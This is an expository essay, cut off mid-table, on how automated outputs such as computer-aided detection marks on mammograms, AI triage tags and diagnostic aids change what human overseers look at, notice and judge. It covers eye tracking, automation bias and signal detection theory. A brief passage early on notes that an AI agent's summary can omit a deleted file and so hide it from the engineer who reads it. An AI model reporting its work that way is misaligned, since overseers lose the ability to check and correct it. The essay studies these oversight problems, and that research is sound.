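# Overseers whose perception is filtered by the system they oversee

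## What it means for a system to filter what its overseer sees

Automated systems that do consequential work usually have an overseer, a person whose job is to catch and correct the system's errors. Often that person learns what is happening partly from the system's own output. For example, software may draw boxes on an X-ray before the radiologist has finished reading it, or an engineer may read an AI agent's summary of its work instead of the log. Psychologists and engineers studied such arrangements long before today's AI systems existed, mostly in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. The system's output could weaken oversight by changing what people look at and notice, or how they judge what they have noticed.

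For example, a radiologist might read a routine screening mammogram (a set of breast X-rays) with computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious regions on medical images. The software draws a box around some harmless white specks in the left breast but doesn't mark a small cancer in the right. The radiologist examines the specks, dismisses them and passes the case as normal.

When a radiologist working with an AI misses a visible cancer that the AI didn't mark, the file shows only that the radiologist missed it. The radiologist may never have looked at that area, may have looked without noticing anything, or may have seen a faint density, hesitated, and let it go because the AI hadn't drawn a box there. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten British screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the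 AI had missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it.

### Marking, selecting and replacing

A box on an X-ray is an overlay, meaning output drawn on or beside the image that the overseer must inspect. The image itself stays complete. Computer-aided detection tools of this type have been available for breast screening since 1998. As Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues explain in *Computer Aided Detection*, the designers meant the marks only to draw attention, and left the person reading the mammogram to classify what was inside them. In the usual procedure, the reader interprets the mammogram unaided, switches on the marks, checks for anything overlooked and revises the first assessment if necessary. One leading tool had a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, but in one study it placed about two marks on each case. Since few women in screening have cancer, most of its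 marks in routine use would be false positives.

A mark also indicates that the software found nothing in the rest of the image, which the reader may or may not treat as information.

Systems can also determine which cases a person sees, what order they arrive in, or how they are labeled. In a study of German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI-supported viewer tagged some examinations "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before choosing their software. The viewer also had a tab that showed only those examinations, one after another, for faster reading. Some radiologists went through all the "normal" cases in that viewer and then switched to different software, without AI, for the others, so the tag influenced which tool they used as well as how they read.

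Selection also changes how rare the targets are. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, calculated in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer and software sets aside half of the cases, the share among the remaining cases rises only to 0.8%. He raised this because people miss more targets when targets are rarer. By the same logic, readers should be more likely to miss a cancer among the cases tagged "normal", where cancers are rarer still and the label suggests there are none.

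A system filters most completely when it replaces the raw material with its own account of it, such as a summary of what an AI agent did or a diagnosis that stands in for a panel of instruments. In a simulated spacecraft life-support system that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used in *Misuse of automation*, an automated aid diagnosed each fault, while the tank levels and flow rates stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them for a ten-second view. Checking the diagnosis took a little effort each time, but checking a written summary can take much more. A radiologist can still find a tumour on an X-ray when the software fails to draw a box around it, but an overseer can't discover a deleted file by rereading a summary that omits it.

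Many products mix these forms. The practical differences for oversight are what the person can still access and how much effort that takes.

### From target to report

To report a target correctly, an overseer has to look at it, notice that something is there, recognise it as the sort of thing that matters, and then decide to report it.

The eyes move in jumps, up to about four a second, and pause between them. Each pause is a fixation, which an eye tracker can record. Around each fixation is a limited area from which the person reading the image can extract useful detail. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) cite an estimate of 3.5 degrees of visual angle for the radius of this area when the reader is looking for lung nodules, the small round spots that can be early cancers. In another study they review, observers who saw a chest X-ray for 300 milliseconds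 detected half as many nodules when these were 5 degrees from the point of fixation. Any claim that a reader "examined 80% of the image" therefore depends on the assumed size of that area. Wu and Wolfe place more trust in comparisons, such as a finding that a reader covered more of the image under one condition than under another.

Reading an image well doesn't require looking at all of it. In one study, radiologists searching lung scans covered an average of 26% of the lung tissue, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Experts look at less of an image than novices because they know where targets seldom occur. An overlay that narrows a reader's search could therefore guide it as an expert would or interfere with the reader's own expertise, and we can't tell which from coverage alone.

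A person can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. This is called inattentional blindness when the object is fully visible but unexpected and the person's attention is on something else. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules, and the last stack contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of them did not notice it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. Several radiologists objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, and a missed gorilla is indeed a poor model of a missed tumour. But in a later laboratory task, ordinary observers searched for both specific pictures and broad categories, such as animals or hats, and missed over 30% of the category targets even though they knew to look for them.

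People are poor at remembering where they have looked. In another experiment from the same laboratory, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought their eyes had been. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An overseer's sincere report of having checked part of a scene is therefore weak evidence that they did.

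For this reason researchers rely on eye tracking to sort misses. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who pioneered the method in radiology, divided the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays into three classes, with cut-offs that Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) set out in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*:

- In a search error, no fixation fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. About 30% of misses were of this type.
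- In a recognition error, the eyes came that close but stayed less than 600 milliseconds. These made up about 25%.
- In a decision error, the eyes stayed longer than 600 milliseconds and the radiologist still did not report the nodule. These made up about 45%.

By this classification most of the gorilla misses were recognition errors.

Researchers infer the classes from how long an eye tracker records the reader's eyes near a spot, taking a long stay to mean that the reader had recognised something. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* notes that a single cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. A reader could stare at a difficult lesion for a full second without recognising it. The percentage of errors in each class also varies with the material. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical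 image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively few in one study of lung CT scans, and there were almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon, where most misses were recognition errors.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* uses a cruder division that does not depend on gaze, and its results are broadly similar. It attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to failing to identify a visible abnormality and 20–40% to misinterpreting one they had identified. Kundel and Nodine's comparable figure, for search and recognition errors together, is 55%. So radiologists often make errors of both perception and judgment before any software marks the image, and an overlay could plausibly affect either.

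### Ability and willingness to report

Two rates describe an overseer's accuracy. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real targets reported. Specificity is the share of target-free cases correctly passed, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is much use alone, since a mammogram reader can raise sensitivity just by recalling more women for further tests.

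Signal detection theory separates two quantities that determine this pair of rates, discriminability and the criterion. It assumes that every case produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind, and that the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for targets and one with a lower average for non-targets. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the observer reports a target.

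Suppose a reader has 80% hits and 10% false alarms. For 80% of the target curve to lie above the criterion, the criterion must sit 0.84 standard deviations below the target peak. For only 10% of the non-target curve to lie above it, it must sit 1.28 above the non-target peak. The peaks are therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 apart. In symbols,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve (z of 10% is −1.28, hence the plus sign in the sum).

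If hits fall to 60%, the criterion sits only 0.25 below the target peak. If false alarms have also fallen, to about 3%, it sits 1.87 above the other peak, and the distance between the peaks is again 2.12. This reader separates cancers from harmless tissue as well as before but is less willing to report a cancer. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have dropped to 1.53, a real loss of ability.

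The table applies these rates to 10,000 screened women, 40 of whom have cancer, the prevalence in Wolfe's example. It gives the criterion as its distance above the midpoint between the two peaks, so a higher number means a more reluctant reader.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion | Cancers reported | Healthy women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 32 | about 1,000 |
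| Less willing to report | 60% | 3.1% | 2.12 | 0.81 | 24 | about 310 |
| Less able to discriminate | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 24 | about 1,000 |
| Baseline, with a quarter of each image unseen | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 | 24 | about 750 |

The less willing reader misses eight more cancers but spares about 690 healthy women a recall. Some screening programmes might accept that trade-off and others would not, but a reader who can no longer see the cancers is a different problem.

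The last row shows how the method can mislead. It describes a reader who judges everything in view as the baseline reader does but never looks at a quarter of each image. That quarter is assumed to contain a quarter of the cancers and a quarter of the harmless spots that would have caused false alarms, so both rates fall by a quarter. The reader then appears somewhat less discriminating and much more cautious, although the reader's judgment has not changed. Hits and false alarms can therefore fall together because the reader failed to look, so the two rates need to be interpreted alongside a record of gaze or some other test of what the person saw.

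### Automation bias

Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s introduced the term automation bias for relying on automated output instead of checking or weighing other evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, quoted by Reichenbach and colleagues, described automated output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the system did not flag it. The missed cancer in the right breast would be an omission error if the radiologist would have caught it without the software.

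Alberdi and colleagues define automation bias as a person making more errors with an aid than without it, so it can't be diagnosed from one assisted mistake. Yet an aid can improve performance overall and still cause particular errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates on the whole, but it also led them to abandon a correct estimate for an incorrect one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make them more severe.

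The terms commission and omission describe whether the system gave wrong advice or gave no alert, but not the step at which the person failed. An operator who follows a wrong diagnosis may never have opened the instruments that contradicted it, or may have read and discounted them. Reichenbach and colleagues add a further possibility, "looking-but-not-seeing", in which the operator opens every relevant reading but does not take in what it shows. An omission error can likewise begin with what the operator perceives or with how they judge it.

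A reader is sometimes right to discount their own impression. If a reader gives even odds that a faint density is cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless densities, then the absence of a mark lowers the chance of cancer from 50% to 10%, and the reader is right to relax. But the 90% is an average over easy and hard cancers, and in the data that Alberdi and colleagues analysed, the software tended to fail on the same cancers that readers missed unaided. If it marks only half of the cancers that look this faint, the absence of a mark should lower the reader's estimate only to about 36%, which is still ample reason for a recall.

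### Why the step matters

The label of one early CAD device told users that they "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" when the device had not marked it. This instruction, like a general one to think critically about the output, applies to readers who have noticed a finding and are weighing it. It doesn't help a reader who never noticed the cancer. A warning might still help if it made people search more thoroughly, but it would have to change where they look, and people know little about where they have looked.

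A warning can fail even at the decision step. Alberdi and colleagues observe that the label could help only readers who were aware of using the marks in this way. They also conjecture that the software may influence readers who follow the procedure exactly. A reader who knows that the software will give a second opinion may demand more evidence before deciding on a recall in the first, unaided look. If no mark then appears, the reader keeps the first decision. The software has raised this reader's threshold for recall, even though the reader never withdrew a recall because a mark was missing.

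If readers miss something because they never looked at it, a designer can withhold the marks until they have searched the whole image. If they looked at it but didn't recognise it, sending them back to the spot may help. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists did better when Kundel, Nodine and a colleague showed them the places where their eyes had lingered but they had reported nothing. In other settings, feedback that only shows people where they have looked has been less useful.

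## How experiments separate failures of seeing from failures of judgment

Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to work out at which step an overseer failed: how often people find targets the system left unmarked, where they look, what they say they saw, and their hit and false-alarm rates. Each leaves some explanations open, so the more informative experiments combine two or more.

### What each measurement can show

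An experimenter can test whether an overlay does harm by comparing how often people find the same unmarked targets with and without it. Taib and colleagues found that this rate fell from 71% to 39% among screening readers. The result shows that readers missed more cancers when they worked with the AI, but not why.

A gaze record can sometimes rule out a failure of judgment. If a reader's eyes never came close enough to a cancer to pick it up, the reader can't have weighed it and let it go. But a record that shows the reader looked at the cancer doesn't rule out a failure of seeing. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, call fixation a poor proxy for noticing. In one experiment they review, forty nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was going into shock from loss of blood, and the experimenters scored them on whether they looked at the relevant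 vital signs. Hults and colleagues preferred to count the 26 students who looked for at least 200 milliseconds and still did nothing about the problem. Even this group could include both students who didn't take in the numbers and students who read them but didn't grasp what they meant.

How long an object was in view is also weak evidence that anyone noticed it. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, Wood and Simons (2019, *Now or never*) doubled or tripled how long an unexpected object stayed visible, and this barely changed how many people noticed it. Those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared. The experiments varied how long the object was displayed, not how long anyone's eyes rested on it, so the result doesn't bear directly on Kundel and Nodine's 600-millisecond cut-off. It does undercut the common argument that somebody must have seen a thing because it was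 on the screen for a whole minute.

People tend to under-report what they saw when experimenters simply ask them. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told participants that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If each of them either knew the side or guessed, about 27% of them knew.

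In later experiments, Nartker and colleagues also put the question to people who had been shown no extra object. In one experiment, about 7% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had been shown an object. These rates put the criterion 0.45 standard deviations above the midpoint, so people were reluctant to say yes. They may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that a yes would suggest they had neglected the main task. An overseer questioned after an accident may have a further reason to say no, since it can be easier to deny having seen a problem than to admit having seen it and not acted.

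A specific question with fixed answers ("left or right?") avoids some of this reluctance, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the person was aware of the line at the time. Nartker and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with partial awareness.

Hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on what people can say about their own experience. If an overlay lowers d′, greater caution can't be the whole explanation. But d′ reflects everything that happens before the reader reports a finding. It falls when a reader skips part of the image, as in the earlier table, but it would also fall if the reader looked too briefly or forgot a finding before writing it down.

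Estimating d′ also takes many trials, including some with no target. Experiments on automation often end with a single surprise failure, because a second one would no longer be a surprise. Nartker and colleagues got around the same problem by recruiting about 25,000 people online and analysing their single answers as if one observer had given them all, but a study of radiologists couldn't recruit that many.

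### Eleven people who followed a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened and asked them what they had seen there. They used the simulated spacecraft life-support system described earlier, in which readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and an automated aid gives a cause, which the operator can check against the readings before sending a repair order. Meanwhile, the operator has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

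Each fault in the system has a known set of two to four readings that a person must open to confirm or refute the diagnosis (the most complicated faults also require test interventions). The researchers could therefore tell whether each person had opened everything needed to expose an error, which they couldn't do with a mammogram because no such list exists for one.

In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked without an aid and 42 worked with one of three versions of an aid, which differed in how much of the repair was automated. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them that the aid could err and told them to check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 correctly diagnosed the same fault.

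Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Someone who noticed a contradiction and explained it away would presumably slow down too, so the steady pace suggests that these students hadn't registered a conflict. Manzey and colleagues did not think this was conclusive, so they ran a second experiment.

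This time 88 students used the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. At the end of the session it gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered a questionnaire about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

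- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened all of them and knew that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway and could give no clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues describe the four as cases of "looking-but-not-seeing", by analogy with inattentional blindness. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it was much lower. They would have found a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although they had opened both, according to the computer log.

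The three students may have glanced at the flow meter expecting a standard value, as the aid had led them to, and not noticed that the value was low. They may equally have read the low value correctly, failed to see its significance, and then reconstructed it from the diagnosis they had just accepted. That would be a failure of judgment followed by a failure of memory. Because the questionnaire came after the decision, both accounts predict the same answers. It is also possible that a student opened a reading out of habit and never looked at the number, which the log would not show because it recorded clicks rather than eye movements.

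Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings, so people could usually remember them long enough to answer. This counts against simple forgetting. But the 77 had just discovered a contradiction, which probably made the readings memorable. A fairer comparison would be with students who had checked a correct diagnosis and found nothing odd, but the experimenters didn't give them the questionnaire at that point. If many of those students had also been unable to report the readings, the comparison with the 77 would do little to explain why people follow wrong advice. An experimenter could better separate the two accounts by stopping the simulation while a reading was still open, or just after it closed, and asking for its value before the student had decided anything.

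Eleven cases are also too few to estimate precisely how common each kind of error is. If we treat them as a random sample of such errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share that involves looking without seeing (four of 11) runs from about 11% to 69%. For knowingly overriding the evidence (one of 11), it runs from near zero to about 41%. So the experiment doesn't show that people rarely discount evidence they have noticed.

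The finding that many people erred after a complete check is better supported, because it appeared in both experiments. In total, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened everything needed to refute it. Requiring overseers to open the evidence before approving a system's output would not have prevented those 16 students' errors.

It is unclear how far the split carries over to other work. Manzey and colleagues stress that the students were well trained and that the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A faint density on a mammogram is ambiguous even to an expert, who could much more easily notice it and then explain it away.

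### What an earlier failure changes

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only seven people. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference.

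The early failure seems to have helped at least partly by making students check more of the readings. In the groups with the longer sessions, students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on later faults, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check as thoroughly. There were only two errors among them, too few to show whether they also paid closer attention to what they opened.

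The protection may also be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and told the others only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones as often as the others did. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, the early failure and the final one were both wrong diagnoses. The two results are compatible if people learn to distrust only the function that failed. A reader who has seen software miss a cancer might then become warier of images without marks while still accepting the software's marks too readily. However, the study of missed alarms had only 24 participants, which is a small basis for this explanation.

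### Why a missed cancer is seldom inattentional blindness

Manzey and colleagues compared their four cases to inattentional blindness, and researchers in medicine often use the term for any striking miss. Hults and colleagues define it more strictly. In their view a true test has to meet three criteria:

- The object must be entirely unexpected. If there are several such objects, only the first one that a person notices can count.
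- People must be able to do their main task without detecting the object.
- The experimenter must measure noticing directly, by asking people or by recording an action that clearly reveals it.

The reason for the first two is that people who know something might turn up will reserve some attention for it. They are then dividing their attention, which may be a different process from missing something they gave no attention to. Standard tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples, which Hults and colleagues cite, found that these tests hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object. An employer might therefore be able to select or train people to do better at a divided-attention task, but the same approach may do little to help them notice unexpected objects.

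Hults and colleagues found 15 relevant studies in 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, and had at least one reservation about each study. In one, chiropractic students viewed 20 X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla. Spotting the first gorilla gave students reason to look for more, and the questionnaire they held during the task included a question about whether they knew the famous gorilla study. In another, the experimenters asked anaesthesiologists to point out remarkable findings, which made any abnormality part of the task. Even the original experiment with the gorilla in the lung scans, one of the cleaner ones, didn't specify exactly which answers counted as noticing.

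Several studies, including most of those on augmented views in surgery, used more than one unexpected object, which raises the apparent rate of noticing in two ways. First, a person with a 50% chance of spotting a stray screw and an independent 50% chance of spotting a forgotten wire has a 75% chance of spotting at least one. Second, someone who finds one object may start to look for the other.

The criteria are harder to meet in realistic experiments. In one experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass that was also visible on the last scan. Missing a mass is far more worrying than missing a gorilla, but radiologists know to watch for incidental findings, so some of them were probably also attending to the rest of the scan.

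The same applies to most oversight. An unmarked cancer is an expected kind of target for a radiologist, even if it is rare. By the criteria of Hults and colleagues, a radiologist who misses it has usually failed at search, recognition or divided attention. A surgeon who misses a stray screw while concentrating on steering an instrument comes closer to inattentional blindness. Tests with expected targets don't depend on surprise, so researchers can show the same reader many targets and estimate d′. They can't do this with one person in a true test of inattentional blindness.

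Nartker and colleagues showed that the third criterion also has a weakness. Direct questions are better evidence of noticing than fixations are, but if people are reluctant to say they noticed an object, researchers will classify some of them as blind to it even though they perceived something of it.

### Whether beliefs change what people see

Some psychologists think that beliefs and desires can alter how things look. If they are right, a "normal" tag from the software could make a faint density look fainter, and seeing would be harder to separate from judging. *Cognition does not affect perception*, by Firestone and Scholl, argues that no experiment has demonstrated such an effect. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that report one, and trace the results to six recurring methodological flaws. Most of these flaws are also relevant to experiments with overlays.

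Experimenters can mistake a judgment for a perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When other researchers repeated the experiment, they found the effect if they asked how far away the target felt, taking nonvisual factors into account, but not if they asked how far away it visually appeared. People may also report what they think the experimenter wants. A well-known experiment found that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack, but the effect disappeared when experimenters told people that the backpack held monitoring equipment.

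Effects of memory can also be mistaken for effects of perception. In one experiment, people recognised briefly flashed words about morality, such as "illegal", more accurately than other words, and the experimenters concluded that moral words are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl found a similar advantage for words about clothing. They argue that related words bring each other to mind, so people need less visual information to recognise them. The case of the three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow raises a similar problem.

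Experimenters can also overlook physical differences between the images they compare. In one pair of photographs, a Black face looked darker than a White face although the two had the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most observers thought the faces were of the same race, and one still looked darker. An overlay also changes the image, since a box adds lines and may hide or crowd what is next to it. An experimenter could test whether people respond to what a box means by showing all readers identical boxes and telling some of them that a computer had placed the boxes at random.

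One of Firestone and Scholl's tests takes its name from the painter El Greco. His elongated figures can't be explained by an eye defect that stretched everything he saw, as critics once supposed. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who recall an unethical act see the room as darker. They asked people to match the room's brightness to one of a set of grey patches. If the memory darkened everything, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. People still chose a darker patch, so the effect could not have been on how the room looked.

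The fault that matters most for overlays concerns attention. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention affects what people see, and that people may entirely miss what they don't attend to. They compare a simple shift of attention to moving the eyes or switching off a light, because it changes what the visual system receives but not how it works. On this view, a mark can make a radiologist miss a cancer elsewhere without any belief altering the radiologist's vision.

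Several of the 34 commentaries the journal lists on *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) attack this account of attention. Diane Beck and John Clevenger cite evidence that when people search video clips for humans or vehicles, cells throughout the visual cortex change their tuning to favour the category being sought. Beck and Clevenger conclude that attention reconfigures vision and does much more than select its input. The philosopher Andy Clark reaches a similar conclusion from theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In those theories, attention sets how much weight incoming evidence gets relative to the prediction at every stage of processing.

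Ned Block, also a philosopher, takes a middle position. He describes an experiment in which people saw 12 dots on a five-by-five grid and, after a pause, 12 dots in different places. They had to point to the one place that was empty both times. When they had at least a second and a half to form a mental image of the first set, they could lay it over the second, and they remembered over 90% of the dots. Block regards this as a direct effect of thought on perception, but he believes we can still distinguish the two if we set aside slow, effortful imagery.

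Others defend the original experiments. Emily Balcetis and Shana Cole object that a cover story, such as the one about the monitoring equipment, creates its own expectations. They point to studies that paid people for accurate reports, or that kept both participants and experimenters from knowing who was in which group. Gerald Clore and Dennis Proffitt cite a study without a backpack, in which people with more body fat judged stairs to be steeper.

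Firestone and Scholl have the stronger argument on method, since their repeated experiments show that judgment, memory and compliance produced several of the well-known effects. Their comparison of attention with a light switch is less convincing. They acknowledge that attention sometimes works in richer ways, and if Beck and Clevenger are right, a reader searching for the kind of thing the software marks may process the whole image differently, including the unmarked areas.

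Experiments with overlays can test whether marks change where people look and what they attend to and, with more difficulty, whether people notice what their eyes reach. Either kind of effect is perceptual in the sense that it occurs before the overseer has anything to judge. The experiments don't have to settle the separate question of whether a tag or a missing box changes how the tissue itself looks, and gaze records and catch rates can't answer it. A reader who saw a density as fainter and a reader who saw it normally but gave it less weight could look at the same places and miss the same cancers.

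## How computer marks change where image readers look

A box that software adds to an X-ray stands out from the surrounding tissue, so it easily catches the eye. Readers also know what the box means, and those who think the software is usually right have good reason to look there first. Researchers have measured this effect on gaze in several kinds of medical image, but they have had more trouble establishing how it changes the way readers search the rest of the image.

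In CT colonography, software turns a scan of the abdomen into a virtual flight through the colon, and the reader watches for polyps (growths that can become cancerous) as they cross the screen. In *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance* (2015), Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues had 42 readers watch recordings of 15 such flights, each with one polyp, with and without a computer mark. With the mark, the median time before readers' eyes began to follow the polyp fell from 0.58 to 0.48 seconds, and the share of polyps they identified rose from 74% to 87%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), 27–29% of eye pursuits landed on the polyp immediately with marks, compared with 12–16% without.

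A tenth of a second probably doesn't explain a gain of 13 percentage points. Most misses in this task are recognition errors, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Rads Should Rely on Decision-Making, Not Detection, Skills* describes readers who may have looked at a difficult polyp without consciously registering it. The mark may have helped mainly by making readers look again at something already in view.

Marks on harmless tissue also attract the eye, and Helbren and colleagues found that they could distract readers, especially inexperienced ones, before the polyp appeared. Each flight had only one polyp, so the experiment couldn't show whether a mark makes readers miss a second, unmarked polyp on the screen at the same time. The researchers raised this possibility but left it for later studies.

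### How researchers compute coverage

To test whether marks draw attention away from the rest of an image, researchers often measure coverage, the share of the image or organ that falls near at least one fixation. They draw a circle around each fixation and divide the area inside at least one circle by the total area.

The assumed radius of the circle around each fixation has a large effect on calculated coverage, because a circle's area grows with the square of its radius. Suppose a reader makes eight fixations on an image 20 degrees wide and 30 degrees high, far enough apart that the circles don't overlap. The same eye movements give a coverage of 17% with a radius of 2 degrees, 26% with 2.5 degrees and 51% with 3.5 degrees.

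The circles represent the useful field of view around each fixation, which varies in size. A large, dense mass may be visible many degrees from where the reader is looking, while a faint one in dense breast tissue may be visible only when the reader looks close to it.

Even with a well-chosen radius, a circle on a coverage map may contain a lot that nobody has examined. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, tracked the eyes of 17 readers, most of them radiologists or residents, as they searched 80 mammograms for a single mass. When a reader's eyes were 2 degrees from a mass they hadn't yet looked at, the next eye movement went to the mass only about 30% of the time. Even on images where the reader eventually found the mass, one of the next three movements from 2 to 3 degrees away went there only about 60% of the time. Readers seem to take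 in some of what is near each fixation and then move on.

Wolfe and colleagues therefore replaced the circle with a probability of seeing that falls with distance from the fixation. If one fixation gives a 30% chance of processing a certain spot and another gives 20%, the chance that the reader processed it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 44%.

This treats the two fixations as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is probably too simple. They also repeated the calculation with two other fields, a 5-degree circle in which readers process 70% of locations and a 2-degree circle in which they process everything. The 2-degree circle gave much lower coverage, but the differences between types of case were the same in all three versions. For example, readers covered less of an image when they found the mass than when they didn't.

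This gives some reason to trust studies that compare reading with and without marks, though those studies use the same radius around each fixation in both conditions. If a reader who is thinking about a box takes in less around each fixation, measured coverage can stay constant while the reader sees less.

Wolfe and colleagues also found that readers who missed a mass and reported nothing had covered about as much of the image as readers who correctly judged an image normal. In some misses, the estimated probability that the reader had seen the mass was close to 100%. Three quarters of the images contained a mass, and each trial ended when the reader clicked on something, so the readers may have searched differently than in a clinic. Still, readers can evidently miss a mass without low coverage, and we need to know what they skipped before we can say that skipping it did harm.

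### When unmarked targets are hard to find

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tested the harm directly in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). Forty-seven people without medical training searched artificial images for targets among similar-looking distractors. In some of the searches, simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

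In the first experiment the targets were hard to find. People found 81% of them without CAD. With CAD, they found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. The eye tracker also showed that more of the unmarked targets never received a fixation when people had CAD. Unless people noticed those targets in their peripheral vision and dismissed them, at least some of the additional misses were search failures.

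If we weight the two rates by the share of targets in each group, people with CAD found about 87% of all targets, slightly more than people without it. Drew assessed the simulated CAD less favourably in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, saying that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. If the rates for marked and unmarked targets stayed the same, people using software that marked fewer than about 61% of the targets would find fewer targets than people with no software.

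For an overseer, the average matters less than the catch rate on the targets the system missed, which fell from 81% to 56%.

The second experiment reversed the difficulty by using targets that were easy to find but hard to tell from the distractors. People using CAD again looked at less of the image than people without it, and the reduction was larger than in the first experiment. Yet they did not do significantly worse on unmarked targets.

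So reduced coverage alone can't explain the misses in the first experiment. People probably lost coverage of different things in the two experiments. When every candidate is plainly visible, a searcher can move from one to the next, and ignoring more of the background does no harm. But if a target is visible only up close, any area the searcher skips might contain one. If this is right, an overlay that narrows a reader's gaze is most dangerous when targets are faint and could be anywhere, and much less dangerous when objects are obvious but hard to classify.

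Mammograms contain both kinds of target. A small mass may be nearly invisible in dense tissue, while a cluster of bright specks may be easy to see but hard to interpret. Radiologists also know where cancers tend to occur, and Drew's participants lacked the medical training to know this. We can't assume that either result applies to radiologists without testing it.

### Mammograms and chest films

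Two eye-tracking studies with radiologists appear to disagree about coverage. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found lower coverage when 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms with AI than when they read without it. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found higher coverage with the marks when three radiologists read 180 chest films, 120 of which had a single nodule or mass.

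| | Gommers and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the marks appeared | After the reader clicked a button | From the start |
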